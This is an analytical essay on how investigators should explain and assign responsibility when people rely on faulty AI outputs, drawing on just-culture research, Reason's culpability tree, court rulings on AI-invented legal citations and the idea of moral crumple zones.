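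Explanations of reliance on an AI output can fail in the same way. These are three possible reasons why the benefits caseworker approved the payment without opening the claimant's letter:

| Explanation | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| She expected the summary to report any new letter | A message from the week before, warning a colleague that summaries miss letters scanned the same day |
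| She had no time to open the letter | A log showing that she did nothing for ten minutes before her appointment |
| She thought the payment was too small to matter | Records showing that she regularly opened letters for smaller payments |

All three explanations fit the approval, so it is not evidence for any of them. An investigator who can't fill in the right-hand column for an explanation should remove that explanation from the report.

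Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, reviews the new view of human error and related safety programmes, and finds no published, peer-reviewed evidence that any of their propositions is valid. He adds that traditional safety managers already studied how work differs from the written plan. One of his main counterexamples is weak. He contrasts deep-sea fishing skippers, who decide alone and keep fishing in dangerous weather, with fleets under formal safety rules, where the rate of fatal accidents halved. This supports regulating fishing but has little bearing on how to explain a skipper's decision afterwards.

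His demand for evidence is harder to answer. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, finds that the label covers several research programmes and three versions of Dekker's own position, so it is not obvious what a researcher should test. Young (2024), in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, shares the defenders' approach but concedes that researchers often try out methods of analysis on finished accident reports, which is largely self-fulfilling. He thinks the true test is whether a method leads investigators to better evidence or findings during an investigation.

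A large organisation could run such a test by randomly assigning similar incidents to investigators who do or don't reconstruct the person's situation, then counting how many incidents recur. If 20% normally recur, it would need about 200 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. The VA receives about 180,000 reports a year, so it could probably find that many. Until someone runs this test, the case for the principle rests on historical examples and the quality of the explanations it produces.

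### From explanation to excuse

Philosophers distinguish the reasons people act on from the facts that count in favour of an act. The caseworker acted on her belief that nothing had changed, but something had, and the payment was wrong. Local rationality concerns only the reasons people act on, so it cannot show that the payment was justified.

Saying that a decision made sense can still bear on blame, because we often excuse people who could not have known better, and critics think we do so too easily. In 2009 the doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals should penalise staff who keep ignoring established safety rules, such as those on hand washing. Parker and Davies (2020), in *No Blame No Gain?*, object that defenders of a "no blame culture" fail to separate blaming people from holding them responsible. They argue that people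 are responsible for an error to the extent that they could have foreseen it and had control over what they did, but that blaming them also requires judging that the error reveals a significant flaw in their character or motives.

Both conditions come in degrees. A senior doctor can be more responsible than a junior one for the same decision, because she knows more and has more control. By this standard, Edwards's fever reduced his control, but his years of reporting on AI made the danger easier for him to foresee. Someone who is responsible in this sense may owe an apology or need further training without deserving punishment.

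Safety managers have tried to turn such distinctions into procedures. The psychologist James Reason defined a just culture, in words that the magazine SHP quotes, as an atmosphere of trust that encourages people to report safety information while leaving them clear about where the line lies between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. To find that line, he devised a culpability tree in the 1990s. A manager works through these questions in order:

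1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Did drugs, alcohol or illness affect them?
3. Did they knowingly break a rule, and was the rule workable?
4. Could someone else with the same motivation, competence and qualifications have made the same error in similar circumstances? This is the substitution test.
5. Have they acted unsafely before?

In Vietnam Airlines' published version, someone who passes the substitution test is "likely to be blameless". If they fail, the manager looks for causes such as poor training before considering negligence. A history of unsafe acts isn't grounds for presuming guilt, but it may mean that the person needs training or counselling.

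Most of these questions are easy to answer for Edwards. He did not intend harm, he was ill, and by his own account he did not know that the article contained AI text. His editor's review found no other problems in recent work. The result therefore depends on the substitution test and its wording. Almost any reporter with a fever *could* mix up two notes, but it is much less certain that most *would* have published the quotations without looking at the blog post again. *Promote a culture of openness and learning*, from the UK's nursing regulator, the NMC, uses the stricter "would". If only one of twelve peers approved the caseworker's payment, she would pass the "could" version of the test and probably fail the "would" version.

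People also disagree about where to draw the line between honest error and recklessness. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short videos of unsafe care to 449 Spanish health workers, managers and members of the public. Participants classified each act as an honest error, at-risk behaviour (skipping a safeguard, often because the risk seems small) or reckless behaviour. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless acts, at 67.4%. Some mismatches may be the researchers' mistakes, because they settled their classification by consensus.

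These results partly support Dekker's *Just culture*, which argues that no act is culpable in itself and asks who gets to decide which acts are. They also suggest that people recognise the worst conduct fairly well. Relying on an unchecked AI output will usually fall in the middle category, where agreement is poor.

England's health service has gradually limited the use of such tools. NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced an incident decision tree based on Reason's work, and its *Being fair tool* (2025) has since replaced the guide. Managers may use the new tool only when a safety investigation raises concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practise, and NHS England says it is "not for routine use". Investigating first makes sense because the last three questions in Reason's tree are hard to answer without knowing what the person knew and what their colleagues normally did.

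### The lawyer's duty to check

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, by contrast, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 said it intended to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for patently frivolous arguments. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a lawyer who had cited a case that ChatGPT invented. The court held that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on, and so confirm that the cases exist.

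The High Court in London took the same view in June 2025, when it ruled on two sets of false citations together. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor apparently trusted the client and did not knowingly use AI. The judges still held him to his duty, and thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for the accuracy of legal research.

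Beliefs can still matter when a court decides on a penalty. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* raised the question of sanctions himself, so the law he applied required him to find bad faith before imposing them. Steven Schwartz's beliefs about ChatGPT were therefore relevant to the penalty, but they did not release him from the duty to read what he cited.

It may seem harsh to hold people to a duty when they had no idea that anything was wrong. Philosophers discuss this as culpable ignorance, in which someone does wrong unwittingly, but only because an earlier failure, called a "benighting" act, left them ignorant. Some think that only the earlier failure is blameworthy. Goodrich, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, defends the moderate view that the person is also culpable, though not necessarily fully, for what followed.

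A lawyer's benighting act is easy to find because the profession has always expected lawyers to read their authorities. For the caseworker, an investigator would have to look for one. Skipping a training session on the limits of the summaries might count. If nobody offered training, the office is responsible for her ignorance.

### When everyone would have done the same

The substitution test has a more serious weakness than its wording, which is that people can pass it by following a harmful practice that most of their colleagues share. Suppose that summaries omit a new letter 4% of the time, that three-quarters of caseworkers approve payments without opening letters, and that each wrong payment costs £1,000. Among 1,000 claims with an important new letter, the office will make 30 wrong payments and lose £30,000. Each caseworker who made one can still truthfully say that most colleagues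 would have done the same.

Aveling, Parker and Dixon‐Woods (2015) give an example of this in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* They observed five hospitals, three in England and two in Africa, for more than 660 hours. In one of the African hospitals, a very sick baby waited several hours for fluids and antibiotics. The junior doctor said first that the parents had not brought the drugs and then that they were out of stock, but a senior doctor found them nearby within minutes. The junior doctor had hardly looked, because everyone there assumed that nothing was ever available. He would probably have passed a substitution test, since many of his colleagues would have done the same. Aveling and colleagues conclude that the perceptions of people in a workplace can be an unreliable guide to moral responsibility.

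Defenders of the test can reasonably reply that 9 passes out of 12 clear the caseworker and are also strong evidence against the office's way of working. According to the NMC, if someone with similar experience and qualifications would have acted the same way, there are likely to be wider issues to address. Reason similarly argued in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that when different people keep having the same kind of accident, the causes must lie partly in the workplace.

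The reply works only if someone then acts on the evidence. Judges have sometimes forced people to act by refusing to accept common practice as a defence. In 1928, two tugs without working radios lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs were already at sea when the forecasts went out, and would have taken shelter, as other tows did, if their crews had heard them. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the American judge Learned Hand held the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

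An investigator can apply Hand's idea by running the peer comparison twice, first with colleagues from the same office and then with caseworkers from an office that keeps summaries and letters side by side. The first group would show what is normal, and the second would help show whether it is good enough. If only the second group opens the letter, disciplining one caseworker would be unfair, but it would be negligent to leave the practice unchanged.

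The principle of local rationality therefore does not excuse a decision, because explaining why the decision made sense does not settle whether anyone is to blame. The objection that it does is fair against any report that explains why a decision made sense and then recommends nothing.

### Accounts given under threat

A person who may lose her job has a motive to improve her story. If the AI summary no longer exists, the caseworker can claim that it contained whatever would help her. Aveling and colleagues found this kind of distortion in the African hospitals, where trainees feared humiliation and possibly corrupt prosecutions, and what they reported or wrote in patients' records was not always what had happened.

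The threat can also come from outside the workplace. In 2022, a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide for giving a patient the wrong drug, an error she had reported herself. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that hospital leaders now have to restore their staff's lost faith. Macrae, whose research helped lead to England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, warned that staff will answer safety investigators legalistically and defensively if they see them as gathering evidence for prosecutors.

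Rough arithmetic shows how much the threat of dismissal matters. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the caseworker trusted the summary or that she suspected a gap and relied on it anyway. If she trusted it, she will almost certainly say so, perhaps 98% of the time. If she suspected a gap and faces dismissal, she might still claim to have trusted it 90% of the time, so her statement raises the probability that she trusted it only from 50% to 52%. If she had nothing to fear, she might make that false claim only 40% of the time, and the same statement would raise the probability to 71%.

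This is the practical reason to keep safety and conduct investigations apart. Young says that to gain a witness's trust, a safety interviewer has to make clear that nobody is looking for blame or liability. Macrae called for a limited "safe space" in health care, and a 2022 Act later restricted the disclosure of what staff tell England's health investigators. Few newsrooms or benefits offices have an independent body of this kind. *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* found that individuals may still feel blamed even where investigators concentrate on systems.

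Sympathetic investigators can distort an account as well. Sherratt et al. (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of No Blame Ideology*, analysed 34 simulated interviews by construction safety experts. Interviewers committed to avoiding blame became reluctant to explore what people had done and decided, and concentrated on objects, paperwork and procedures. Sherratt et al. call this "New Blame", and think that at its extreme it makes accidents look like acts of God. In an AI case, the interviewer might ask about the chatbot's hallucinations but not about what the user did between reading the answer and sending it on.

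The best protection is evidence from before anyone knew about the failure. The caseworker's message calling the claim "straightforward" is much stronger evidence than her later statement. If someone who trusted the summary would write such a message 60% of the time, and someone taking a chance only 10% of the time, the message raises the probability that she trusted it from 50% to 86%. Records can be false too. Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered patients for years, altered their records to make the deaths look natural, but his surgery's computer had stored the real times of his changes. Automatic timestamps are more reliable than notes that the person could edit. Psych Safety uses the Shipman case to argue that investigators should examine intent and never assume it.

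Investigators can also write down a less flattering explanation, such as "she suspected a gap and took a chance", and look as hard for evidence of it as they did for the sympathetic one. If the records fit both equally well, they should report that the reason is unknown. The objection is therefore right about many cases in which the AI output is gone, no other records survive and the person's job is at stake. Even then, investigators can recommend changes to the work, which rarely depend on what one person believed.

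### Where responsibility lands

Woods and Cook observe that investigators of human error tend to stop searching for causes when they find the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system may bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure despite having had only limited control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

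One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. A presidential commission criticised the training and the control room, but named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident.

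The aftermath of the Tempe crash looks similar. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had no say in the decisions to remove the second operator from the car and to delay emergency braking by one second. But she had full control over her phone, so the idea of a crumple zone better explains why Uber was not charged than why she was convicted.

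Official policies can create crumple zones in advance. In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies let agencies and suppliers shift accountability onto front-line staff. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works.

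The opposite danger is that investigators excuse the operator, then the manager, then the supplier, until nobody is left to hold responsible. This risk grows as researchers widen their attention from one person and one machine to whole organisations, a shift described in *State of science*, a review of changing views of human error. If the caseworker's reasons count, so do the reasons of the manager who set the target of 40 renewals and the supplier who programmed the system to delete summaries.

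However, responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this sharing of responsibility the problem of many hands, and Aveling and colleagues use his two criteria for deciding whom to consider responsible. A person's act or omission must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Several people can meet both criteria for one failure. To hold someone accountable, Aveling and colleagues also require that the person knew the standard, had the job of meeting it, and had enough freedom and resources to do so.

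Applied to the benefits office, where the software did not process new letters until the evening, these conditions point away from the caseworker:

| Person | What they could have changed | What they knew or could easily have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Opening this letter | Nothing on her screen suggested a gap |
| Team manager | The weekly target, and random checks of summaries against files | How often summaries were wrong, after a day or two of checking |
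| Buyer of the system | Whether the office kept summaries, and what the supplier had to disclose | How long new letters took to reach the AI, by asking |
| Supplier | A warning on screen when letters were waiting | The delay, since it ran the software |

The principle itself supports a stricter standard for the last three. People act sensibly within limits of time, attention and knowledge, and those limits are usually looser at the blunt end. The caseworker had three minutes and one summary, while the buyer probably had months and could have asked for tests. An investigator should still find out what the buyer's situation was, but a lack of time to ask is a much less plausible explanation for a decision that took half a year.

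Managers can also lack power. In Aveling and colleagues' study, managers in England complained that outside targets and restrictions frustrated their efforts to make care safe, and senior managers in Africa complained that regional or national authorities had refused them staff. The inquiry should then continue upwards and name the authority that could have changed the conditions. It has to stop somewhere, because general pressures such as tight budgets are also present in offices where nothing goes wrong. A sensible place to stop is the last person or body that could have made a specific change and had reason to know it was needed.

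Dekker would make accountability forward-looking, so that the people who can change the conditions have to explain what they will do next. That suits the buyer and the supplier, but a claimant who had to repay money might also want to know who should have acted earlier, which the table also shows. The judges in London asked for both kinds of accountability in 2025. They referred the lawyers who had filed false citations to their regulators, and said that in future cases the court would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had done their part to prevent such filings.
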